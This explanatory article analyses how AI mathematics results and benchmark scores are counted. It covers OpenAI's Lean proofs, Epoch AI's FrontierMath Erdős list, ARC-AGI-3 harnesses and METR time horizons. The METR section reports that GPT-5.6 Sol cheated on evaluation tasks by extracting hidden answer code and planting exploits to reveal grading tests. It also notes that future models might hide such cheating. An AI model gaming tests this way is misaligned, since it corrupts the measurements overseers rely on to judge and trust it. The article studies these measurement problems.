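This reply is right that such proofs are possible, and it applies to more than one result. If the Lean proofs cover about 156 main results and their formal statements match the questions, the October release shows that one model proved at least that many results within six weeks of the start of its training. Unpublished failures cannot reduce that minimum. Even if most of the unchecked manuscripts turned out to be wrong, the achievement would still be remarkable. Michael Douglas of Harvard University said that the day of publication marked the start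 of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

The reply also holds only if the checked statement is the right one. Hindustan Times describes a study in which Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The existence claim probably still holds, but we know this only because specialists compared the two versions.

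Lean also cannot show where an idea came from. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. Liu mentions a similar concern that key ideas behind some of the August results came from researchers' unpublished work. If either claim is true, the affected proofs would still be correct, but they would be weaker evidence that an AI system can solve the problems without those ideas.

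Finally, we can learn little from a correct proof about how often the model succeeds or how much each success costs. Suppose a model finds a proof in one of every 10,000 attempts, at $200 per attempt. The model can find the proof, but the expected cost is $2 million. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts at the same price would have an expected cost of $2,000. That difference would matter a great deal to a mathematician deciding whether to use either model, but the published proof would look the same in both cases.

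### What the advisory group requested and what OpenAI withheld

After the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than 8,000 people signed a statement by mathematicians criticising OpenAI for rushing out its result without a proper write-up or citations. OpenAI then approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead formed an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members accept no payment and have no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, writes that they signed nothing that limits what they can say publicly, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements.

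AGMAI published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September, after more than 600 people had replied to its survey. The paper opens with a request that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. The rest is advice for companies that do so anyway. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* summarises this advice as publishing results promptly, disclosing details such as the model, prompts and compute, and not turning breakthroughs into marketing exercises.

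OpenAI consulted the group before the October release and followed part of this advice.

| Request | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Continued, and called further testing important |
| Publish promptly through academic channels | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring community-hosted alternatives |
| Name the model | Called it only an internal frontier model |
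| Publish the prompts | Withheld them |
| Disclose the compute | Gave an average but no figures for individual problems |

The Association for Human Mathematics, an organisation that opposes AI-generated mathematics, accused OpenAI of overlooking the central premise of the group's advice, according to *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* in The Indian Express. Engadget reported that the group had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reported that it had not endorsed the findings, which fits the advisory role the group describes on its website.

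The amount of human guidance remains unclear without the prompts, as with many earlier announcements. Compute figures for individual problems would show whether a few results used far more compute than the three-hour average.

Sutherland asked for the problems that the model had failed to solve. "That is how open science works", he said. The full list of 4,000 would let other people sort the problems by subject and difficulty and see where the model failed. They could also give the same problems to an older model, which would be the most direct way to find out how much of the October total was due to a better model. OpenAI could publish the failures and keep a smaller set private for its own testing, since future models could train on published problems and their solutions.

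Outsiders can avoid depending on a company's choice of problems by fixing a list themselves. Bloom did this with the 68 Erdős problems that Epoch AI uses as a benchmark, all of which were open in August.

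## FrontierMath Erdős: one list of problems, several different counts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, runs FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark built on Bloom's list. It avoids the main faults of company announcements because Bloom fixed the list in advance, every model gets the same budget and Epoch reports every outcome. But the same list can still give counts of two, three, five or 17 solved problems, and only the count of two is a benchmark score.

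### The list and the rules

Bloom chose about a tenth of the 652 problems listed as unsolved on his site in August 2026, looking for the hardest and most interesting. Adamczewski and Bloom write that a human solution to each problem had to merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. There was no upper limit on difficulty. Problem 1, for example, dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest of Erdős's questions that was still open.

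The list contains 68 conjectures from 65 numbered problems. The difference comes mostly from the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which asks how many colours the plane needs so that no two points at distance one have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and Epoch made each value a separate conjecture. A proof that the answer is 5 could therefore settle all three. Counting conjectures instead of problems makes little difference to the present scores, since two successes are 2.9% of 68 and 3.1% of 65.

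Each conjecture is a Lean statement, and a model must prove either the statement or its negation. A program called Comparator checks that the proof is valid, adds no assumptions and concerns exactly the statement that Epoch AI set. Fifty of the statements come from Formal Conjectures, the collection that Google used for its AlphaProof Nexus sweep. AI wrote the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them, though in September Epoch was still looking for more experts to check them.

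A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with no human help and limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. All models use the same harness, which lets them run code, use a computer algebra system, delegate tasks to subagents and check their remaining budget. They have no internet access but can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. In the formula for the expected published count, these rules set n to 1 and r to 100%, so only the chance of success p is unknown.

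### The scores

| Model | Conjectures solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release version) | 2 of 68 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |

Astra's first success was a disproof of problem 74, which took 15 hours and cost $218. A graph is a network of points joined by lines, and it is bipartite if two colours are enough to give joined points different colours. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that an infinite graph could be as close to bipartite as one liked and still need infinitely many colours. Astra proved that three colours are always enough if the graph is close enough to bipartite.

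The second success, a proof for problem 126, took 16 hours and cost $247. The problem concerns n different whole numbers and the number of primes that divide the sum of at least one pair of them. Erdős and Turán had proved that this count grows at least as fast as the logarithm of n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster.

Epoch published these scores on 1 September 2026, so the table covers the models of summer 2026. Epoch adds later models to the benchmark's web page, but its list of mathematics posts, Epoch AI's *AI in math*, showed no further article on the results by late November. By then, newer models that may have done better had come out, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, the top two in the ranking that PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes.

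### Two solved conjectures or three

Astra solved a third conjecture during the benchmark run by disproving problem 1, but this cost $405, and Epoch had meant to stop each attempt at $300. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices at the time, so Epoch's software used the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices turned out to be about twice as high, and the attempts that the software stopped at $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572.

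Epoch recalculated the cost of every attempt from its token counts and accepted only solutions that had cost $300 or less, which removed problem 1. Failed attempts still count as failures, because an attempt that failed with $550 would also have failed with $300. But Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that they could not correct for how the wrong budget information affected Astra's work. When Astra had spent $300, its budget tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left, and it might have worked differently with accurate figures.

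Astra solved two of the 68 problems at $300 and three at about $550, and both counts are correct for their budgets. Reporting three would have raised Astra's score by half and compared its result at about $550 with those of four models run at $300.

### Five solved conjectures across all attempts

Epoch made further attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and several variations of the harness. It reported them separately and said that they are not a benchmark score. The table combines these attempts with the benchmark run.

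| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once. It solved none of the other 63, despite completing two to five attempts at 56 of them. The count of five reflects the best of several attempts, and the number of attempts varied by conjecture.

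The pass@k estimator shows how little three attempts can tell us about a single conjecture. For problem 548, n is 3 and c is 1, so

pass@1 = 1 − C(2, 1) / C(3, 1) = 1 − 2/3 = 33%

pass@2 = 1 − C(2, 2) / C(3, 2) = 1 − 1/3 = 67%

pass@3 = 1 − C(2, 3) / C(3, 3) = 1 − 0 = 100%

Despite the last result, Astra could still fail to solve problem 548 in three new attempts. If its true chance per attempt were one third, all three would fail about 30% of the time. The estimator gives 100% whenever k equals n and at least one attempt succeeded, and it is right only on average. With one success in three attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the chance per attempt runs from about 1% to 91%.

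Even 33% is probably too high, because problem 548 is in the table only because an attempt succeeded. Suppose Astra had a 5% chance per attempt on each of 15 conjectures. Three attempts at each would give, on average, two conjectures with exactly one success. The estimated success rate would be 33% for those two and 0% for most of the other 13. The estimator also assumes that conditions were the same for every attempt, but Epoch varied the budget and the harness.

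The costs of the successes also give a rough idea of how Astra's score depends on the budget. At a limit of $200, four of the six attempts at problem 74 and two of the four at problem 126 would have succeeded, so one run would on average solve 4/6 + 2/4, or about 1.2, of the 68 conjectures.

| Limit per attempt | Conjectures solved in one run, on average |
|---|---|
| $100 | 0.3 |
| $200 | 1.2 |
| $300 | 2.0 |
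| $450 | 2.6 |
| $700 | 2.9 |
| $1,400 | 3.2 |

These figures ignore the differences in harness and assume that Astra would have worked the same way with a smaller budget. The figures for budgets above about $550 may be too low, because the failed benchmark attempts stopped at about that level of spending and might have succeeded later. The last row would also require a longer time limit, since the $1,384 solution took 84 hours.

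Raising the limit from $100 to $300 multiplies the expected score by six, but raising it from $300 to $1,400 adds only about one conjecture. Even at $1,400, a single run would solve about three of the five conjectures on average, so the count of five depended on repeated attempts as well as larger budgets.

If Epoch repeated the benchmark run with the same version of Astra and the same $300 budget, the score would probably be two again. All ten successes on problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and all four successes on the other problems cost more. The score could still change, because several of the ten cost more than $240.

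Repeated attempts can also improve the published theorem. Astra found three proofs for problem 126, which show that the number of primes grows at least as fast as n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). Each proof answers Erdős's question and would earn the same credit in the benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom state the strongest result as the theorem and disclose the other two. A company might announce only the strongest, and readers would not learn that other attempts had given weaker results.

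### What a solved conjecture cost

Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that a solution costs about $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. This is a fair estimate if the $300 limit works as intended. In the benchmark run, however, the 65 failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each and the three successful ones cost $870 together, so Epoch must have spent between about $36,000 and $38,000. Epoch's figure of roughly $20,000 for the run corresponds to 68 attempts at $300 each.

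| What the total includes | Total cost | Conjectures solved | Cost per solved conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two successful benchmark attempts | $465 | 2 | About $230 |
| The benchmark run, if every attempt had stopped at $300 | About $20,300 | 2 | About $10,100 |
| The benchmark run at its real cost | About $37,000 | 3 | About $12,400 |
| All attempts, including the benchmark run | Over $220,000 | 5 | Over $44,000 |
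| The extra attempts only | Over $180,000 | 2 more | Over $90,000 |

The extra attempts were expensive partly because Astra kept solving the same conjectures. Nine of its 11 further successes were on problems 1, 74 and 126, which it had already solved, so only two added to the count. Most of the other attempts were on conjectures that it never solved, and the larger budgets made each failure more expensive.

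Spending 11 times the nominal cost of the benchmark run did not produce 22 solutions, so the $10,000 estimate does not extend to a larger budget. But a further solution need not cost $90,000. Epoch was partly testing different settings, and someone who only wanted more solutions could have stopped working on problem 74 after the first solution.

The 14 successful attempts cost $4,566 in total, or about $330 each, which is roughly 2% of what Epoch spent.

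### Seventeen solved by anyone

By 29 October 2026, Epoch's web page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark listed 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) as solved. The page counts solutions by anyone, whether or not AI was involved. Five of the 17 came from Astra's attempts for Epoch, and the other 12 came from elsewhere. In October, OpenAI published solutions to many of the 17 at once, using an unreleased model.

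The 3% and 25% figures, two months apart, do not show that AI's score on the benchmark rose, because they measure different things. The 3% is the result of one attempt per conjecture by one model at $300, while the 25% combines everything anyone tried, with any model, budget and amount of human help. Nobody knows how many attempts the 17 solutions took. The count is also cumulative, like the public tally.

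The instructions differed too. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's prompt told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. OpenAI could also publish a proof in ordinary prose, whereas a proof earns credit in the benchmark only if the model writes it in Lean within the limits.

Still, the count of 17 is better evidence of progress than most public tallies. Bloom chose these problems before anyone had solved them, so nobody can dismiss the 17 as forgotten questions that happened to be easy. He estimates that until August AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. The list could also give a success rate for OpenAI's unreleased model if the company said which of the 68 conjectures were among the roughly 4,000 problems it tried. If it tried all 68, the rate was at most 25%.

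### Whether Astra is better than the other models

Astra's two successes against zero for each of the four other models do not clearly put it ahead. A model with an average chance of success of 4.3% per conjecture would fail all 68 about 5% of the time, so at the 95% confidence level each of the other models could have a true success rate of up to 4.3%, which is higher than Astra's score of 2.9%. If the conjectures were a random sample from a larger pool of similar problems, Astra's two successes would be compatible with a rate between about 0.4% and 10%.

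Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. If Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good, the two successes in their 136 attempts would both belong to the same model about half of the time, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.5. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05. Astra would have needed six successes to Sol's zero to reach that.

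Comparing Astra with all four other models helps only a little. If five equally good models had two successes between them, one model would have both about 20% of the time.

The repeated attempts provide much stronger evidence, because they show that Astra's two successes were not luck. The first success on each conjecture should not be counted, since it is the reason for looking at that conjecture. Astra succeeded in all five remaining attempts at problem 74 and all three at problem 126. GPT-5.6 Sol failed its only attempt at each.

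If Sol were as good as Astra on both problems, there would be a one in six chance that the one failure among these six attempts at problem 74 was Sol's, and a one in four chance of the same on problem 126. The chance of both is one in 24, or about 4%. The extra attempts had larger budgets, but all eight successes cost less than $300, so the larger budgets probably don't explain the difference.

The size of the gap is uncertain, because even if Sol had a 50% chance on each of the two conjectures, it would fail both a quarter of the time. Epoch could test this by giving Sol five more attempts at each, which would cost at most $3,000.

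After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom believe that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs for problem 126 also contain three. Astra therefore did not depend on a single lucky idea for either result. Its two disproofs of problem 1 seem to be essentially the same.

Astra also set a record with a score of 170 on Epoch's index, which combines the results of many mathematics benchmarks, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra was therefore probably the strongest of the five models at mathematics, though the benchmark run alone would not have been enough to show it.

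More attempts at the same 68 conjectures would measure Astra's ability on this list more precisely, but they would hardly narrow the range of 0.4% to 10% for other problems of the same kind. Narrowing it would take more problems, and Bloom has already used those he considered the most interesting.

### The burden of writing proofs in Lean

A model that finds a correct proof still fails if it can't write the proof in Lean within the budget. This can take a lot of extra work. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in prose, but Epoch AI reports that the Lean version had 1.2 million lines. Most of that length came from one deep theorem that the paper could cite but Lean's library did not contain.

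The benchmark therefore measures mathematical and formalisation ability together, and may considerably understate mathematical ability. It may also favour problems with short, elementary solutions. Astra's arguments for problems 74 and 126 are elementary, and Adamczewski and Bloom call its proof of problem 548 "surprisingly short and elegant". Bloom thinks the solution to problem 571 is the most difficult of the five, and its cheapest success cost more than that of any other solved problem. These results are consistent with such a bias, but five solutions are too few to confirm it.

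One model could score higher than another because it is better at mathematics, better at Lean or cheaper to run. Extensions to Lean's library could also raise scores, because models would have less background theory to build. Epoch could avoid this by using the same version of the library for every model.

The benchmark also gives no credit for some results that mathematicians would value. For example, a model would score zero for proving that one of the conjectures implies a famous unsolved problem. Experts might regard that result as settling the question for practical purposes, because proving the conjecture would then be at least as hard as solving the famous problem.

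### How Bloom's choice affects the result

Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that the selection is "very personal and subjective". Another expert would have chosen a different list, and the same models might have scored higher or lower on it. Bloom chose the problems before the test, so he could not favour those that a particular model had solved. But the list could still be unrepresentative of mathematics, or even of Erdős's questions.

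The conjectures are also related. Seven concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers in which no two different pairs have the same sum. Bloom would be surprised if one idea settled all seven, but a single idea could well settle two or three. The calculations above treat the conjectures as independent, so they may understate how much the score could change with a different list.

A score also gives every conjecture the same weight, as the public tally does. The selection narrows the range of difficulty by excluding forgotten questions with routine solutions. The remaining problems still vary in difficulty, since Astra solved problem 74 for as little as $47 but failed at 56 others in 172 attempts.

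### When solutions enter the training data

Future models will probably be trained on published solutions. This had not affected the scores as of 29 October, because the latest published knowledge cutoff among the models Epoch had evaluated was June 2026, before the first solution. For later models, Epoch plans to remove the conjectures that people or AI systems had solved before the training data ended, and to compare all models on the rest.

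This keeps the comparison fair, but it removes the conjectures that showed a difference. If Epoch removed the 17 solved by the end of October, 51 would remain, and all five models from September would score zero, erasing Astra's lead. The remaining conjectures would also be harder on average, because nobody had solved them yet, so a better model might score no higher on the shorter list than Astra did on the full one.

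Some later failures will be informative even without this filter. If a new model fails on problem 74 after its solution has been public for a year, that is evidence that it is weaker than Astra on that problem, since any contamination should have helped it. A success would be hard to interpret, because the model might have memorized the published argument.

### A budget in dollars or in tokens

The $300 limit stays the same from year to year, so the amount of work it buys changes with model prices. In *AI #188*, thezvi reports that OpenAI presented GPT-6.1 Sol in October as a model that came close to Astra's quality at a much lower price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Spent entirely on output, $300 would buy 30 million tokens at that price but only 15 million at twice the price.

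A price cut could raise Astra's score without any change to the model. At half the price, the $405 disproof of problem 1 would cost about $203 and the $363 proof of problem 548 about $182, so both would count. The disproof of problem 1 came from the benchmark run, so the official score would rise from two to three. Correcting Epoch's pricing mistake had lowered the score from three to two.

A limit in tokens avoids this problem because price changes do not affect it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes such a limit for a separate benchmark of open problems, where models get one million output tokens per attempt and four attempts per problem. However, the same number of tokens can take different amounts of computing, because a large model uses more per token than a small one. Some models also need far more tokens than others for the same argument.

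The better budget depends on the question. A dollar limit directly shows a mathematician with $300 to spend what the money will buy. But if the score under that limit rises over several years, the rise will reflect both better models and lower prices. Measuring the models alone requires a limit that price changes do not affect.

Epoch can partly separate the two effects if it keeps the token counts. It used them to correct Astra's score, and it could also use them to find which old solutions would fit within $300 at new prices. For the failed attempts, it would have to rerun the old model with the larger number of tokens that $300 now buys.

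## One model, several scores: repeated runs, harnesses and scoring rules

A team can fix its list of problems in advance and report every outcome, as Epoch AI did with Bloom's 68 conjectures, and still get very different scores for the same model. The score depends on how many runs the team counts, what software it puts around the model and how it scores attempts that break the rules. These choices are easiest to study on benchmarks that a computer can grade, because testers can run them many times.

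### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

FrontierMath, Epoch's older benchmark, consists of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. Tiers 1 to 3 have 290 private problems, and the research-level Tier 4 had 48 in 2025. The answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so a model that only guessed would score about zero. Even one correct answer is therefore good evidence that a model can solve the problem at least some of the time.

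Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 over Tiers 1 to 3.

| Runs counted | Problems solved at least once | Share of 290 | Share if every problem had a 29% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 75% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 94% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | Over 99% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | Nearly 100% |

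GPT-5 gained much less from repeated runs than the last column suggests, because the problems differed in difficulty and it mostly solved the same ones each time.

Each doubling of the number of runs also added less than the one before. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, and going from 16 to 32 added 1.5. Epoch extrapolated that the next doubling would add about half a point, and guessed that the total would stay below 50% no matter how many times it ran the model.

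Epoch drew ten of the unsolved problems at random and made 100 more attempts at each, all of which failed. GPT-5 is therefore unlikely to have had a success rate of several per cent on many of the unsolved problems, but its rate could still have been much lower without being zero. Epoch gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would then succeed once in 1,024 attempts on average, and would need about 709 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success.

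Part of the ceiling may have come from errors in the benchmark. In October 2025, Epoch allowed for errors in 10% of the problems. In June 2026, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five, together more than 40% of the problems in those tiers. Some corrections may not have changed the answer, but when the answer key is wrong, a correct solution fails on every run.

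Epoch also pooled the 32 GPT-5 runs with 95 runs of various models and harnesses. Together, the 127 runs solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) at least once. The 32 GPT-5 runs solved only one problem that no other run in the pool solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the pool that could search the web, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs. Epoch roughly guessed that the total would stay below 70% even with unlimited further runs of all these models.

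In October 2025, a writer could have given 29%, 46% or 57% as the state of the art. The choice affects how much progress a later score seems to show. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the same tiers. That is 21 points above GPT-5's single-run score, four points above its 32-run total and seven points below the total for all models. The 29% score is the most comparable because the 50% also appears to come from one run, although the Pro versions use more inference compute.

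Small differences between single runs mean little. GPT-5 scored 25% in one run and 29% in a later run with ten times the token budget. In the later run, it exceeded the smaller budget on only 3% of the problems, so chance probably explains part of the gain. Because of a bug, both runs used medium reasoning effort when Epoch meant to use high. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 27%, between the two medium scores.

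GPT-5 Pro showed the same effect on Tier 4 in 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes one run through the ChatGPT website and one in Epoch's harness. Each solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%. The runs had only four solved problems in common, so together they solved eight, or 17%.

These 2025 figures show how repeated runs raise a score, but they don't show what current models can do. Tier 4 has since become saturated. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports a score of 98% in September 2026, so further runs could add almost nothing.

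A higher score can mean that models have become more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes, or that they can solve new ones. Epoch AI suggests separating the two by checking whether any earlier model had solved each problem. It did this for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 15 of the 48 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems in one run. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that 11 of the 15 were among the 13 problems that some model had already solved, and that no model had solved the other four before.

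Scores show a comparable trend only if every model gets the same number of runs, preferably several, averaged, with the same version of the problems and the same token budget. The number of problems a model solves at least once over many runs is also worth reporting separately. Epoch argues that if a model can find the right ideas once, its successors are more likely to find them reliably, so this number gives some idea of future scores. Rare successes are also useful now to a mathematician who can check answers quickly.

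### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by trying things out. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses in September 2026. The foundation's write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives a best score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

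The harnesses differ in what information they keep as the model works. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation becomes too long, it replaces older material with a condensed version, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

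OpenAI had pointed out these features two months earlier, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

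ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness. The costs below are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
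| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The two headline scores are each the best of six, and they come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at max to about 80 at low. Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

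More reasoning effort did not always raise the score. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize uses a single run for each setting, so the table cannot show how much of such a difference is due to chance.

ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, but all 12 of Astra's runs cost more. If ARC Prize held earlier models to that limit, some of Astra's lead over them could come from its larger budget.

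ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair basis for comparing companies. The technology news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. That made Astra's score look almost 13 times as high as Sol's. With both models in the Standard harness, Astra's score was still eight times as high.

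The size of the improvement also depends on the harness. With retained reasoning and compaction for both models, Astra's 99.9% is about 2.6 times Sol's 38.3%. The comparison is rough because OpenAI tested Sol on the public games and ARC Prize tested Astra on a different set. Still, a less helpful harness can make relative progress look larger by lowering the older model's score more. ARC Prize reported that Astra wrote unusually precise and compact notes, so part of its gain in the Standard harness may reflect better note-taking.

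The higher score can't show which model is ahead if several models reach it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own harness, compared with 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. The company is assessing its own product, but if the claim is right, Opus 5 and Astra are level at the top of the scale in their best harnesses, while Astra leads by more than 30 points in the Standard harness.

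A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of the games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which a hand-made harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game that the harness's designers knew. The same combination scored zero on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet therefore rejects harnesses built for the benchmark, but he accepts general settings that any customer can turn on. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports his view that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", which he finds acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

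OpenAI argues for the higher figure because it trained its models to keep their reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. In its view, a test that discards the reasoning measures a product that nobody uses. Astra's best run in the Provider Adapter harness also cost 28% less than its best run in the Standard harness, so a customer who wants the games solved has no reason to choose the lower-scoring one. ARC Prize now plans to report both results with clear labels. Readers can then follow each harness's results over time, as long as ARC Prize reruns some older models whenever it changes a harness.

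### Three time horizons from one set of attempts

A scoring rule can change the result after all the attempts are over. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their ability on software tasks by a "time horizon". The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in hours of work for a human expert, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model itself may need much less time to do them.

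According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. METR warns that its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, since it has to extrapolate the curve beyond most of the data.

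In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of attempts.

| What METR did with attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

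METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

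The scoring rule for cheating matters most on tasks where cheating is common. Suppose Sol attempted a long task six times, succeeding honestly once, failing honestly once and cheating four times. Its success rate would be 17% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating attempts are discarded and 83% if cheating counts as success. Long tasks largely determine where the fitted curve falls to 50%, so a few such tasks can change the horizon a lot. Discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

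The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, or between four and five doublings. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was probably not far ahead of the best existing models.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a horizon of 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure, which counts Sol's cheating as success, can't be compared with the other models' horizons because METR scored those models under its usual rule. Their horizons might also rise if METR counted their cheating as success.

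Using one rule for every model is necessary for a trend but not enough, because testers also have to find the cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious attempts, which several people then review. If a later model hid its cheating better, more of it would count as honest success and the estimated horizon would rise. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts affects how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions could change the estimate too.

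METR's time-horizon estimates show why testers should rescore old models when the method changes. In January 2026, METR introduced a larger set of tasks and new software for running them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's therefore grew by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the GPT-4 version, although the models had not changed. If METR had applied the new method only to new models, part of this shift would have looked like sudden progress.

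The chart also omits some models, because METR has limited capacity and publishes a horizon only when it trusts its estimate. In August 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the recent models without a published horizon. Models that cheat a lot are harder to measure, so the missing models may differ from the others in a way that affects the trend.

Sol may be able to do more than the figure of 11.3 hours suggests. A model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Its ability to find and exploit bugs in its surroundings also matters to anyone worried about computer security. But copying an answer from hidden code is very different from doing several days of programming. The figure of over 270 hours is therefore a much weaker guide to Sol's ability than 99.9% is to Astra's, because Astra still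 got its higher ARC-AGI-3 score by playing the games.

### The first solution and the first model able to find it

People often date an ability by the first published success. Epoch could test this practice in March 2026, when AI first solved a problem from FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems whose solutions a computer program can check. The problem, from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, was to find a method for building larger hypergraphs (collections of points and of groups of those points) that avoid a certain pattern. Brian and Larson had tried several times to find one, and Brian estimated that an expert would need one to three months.

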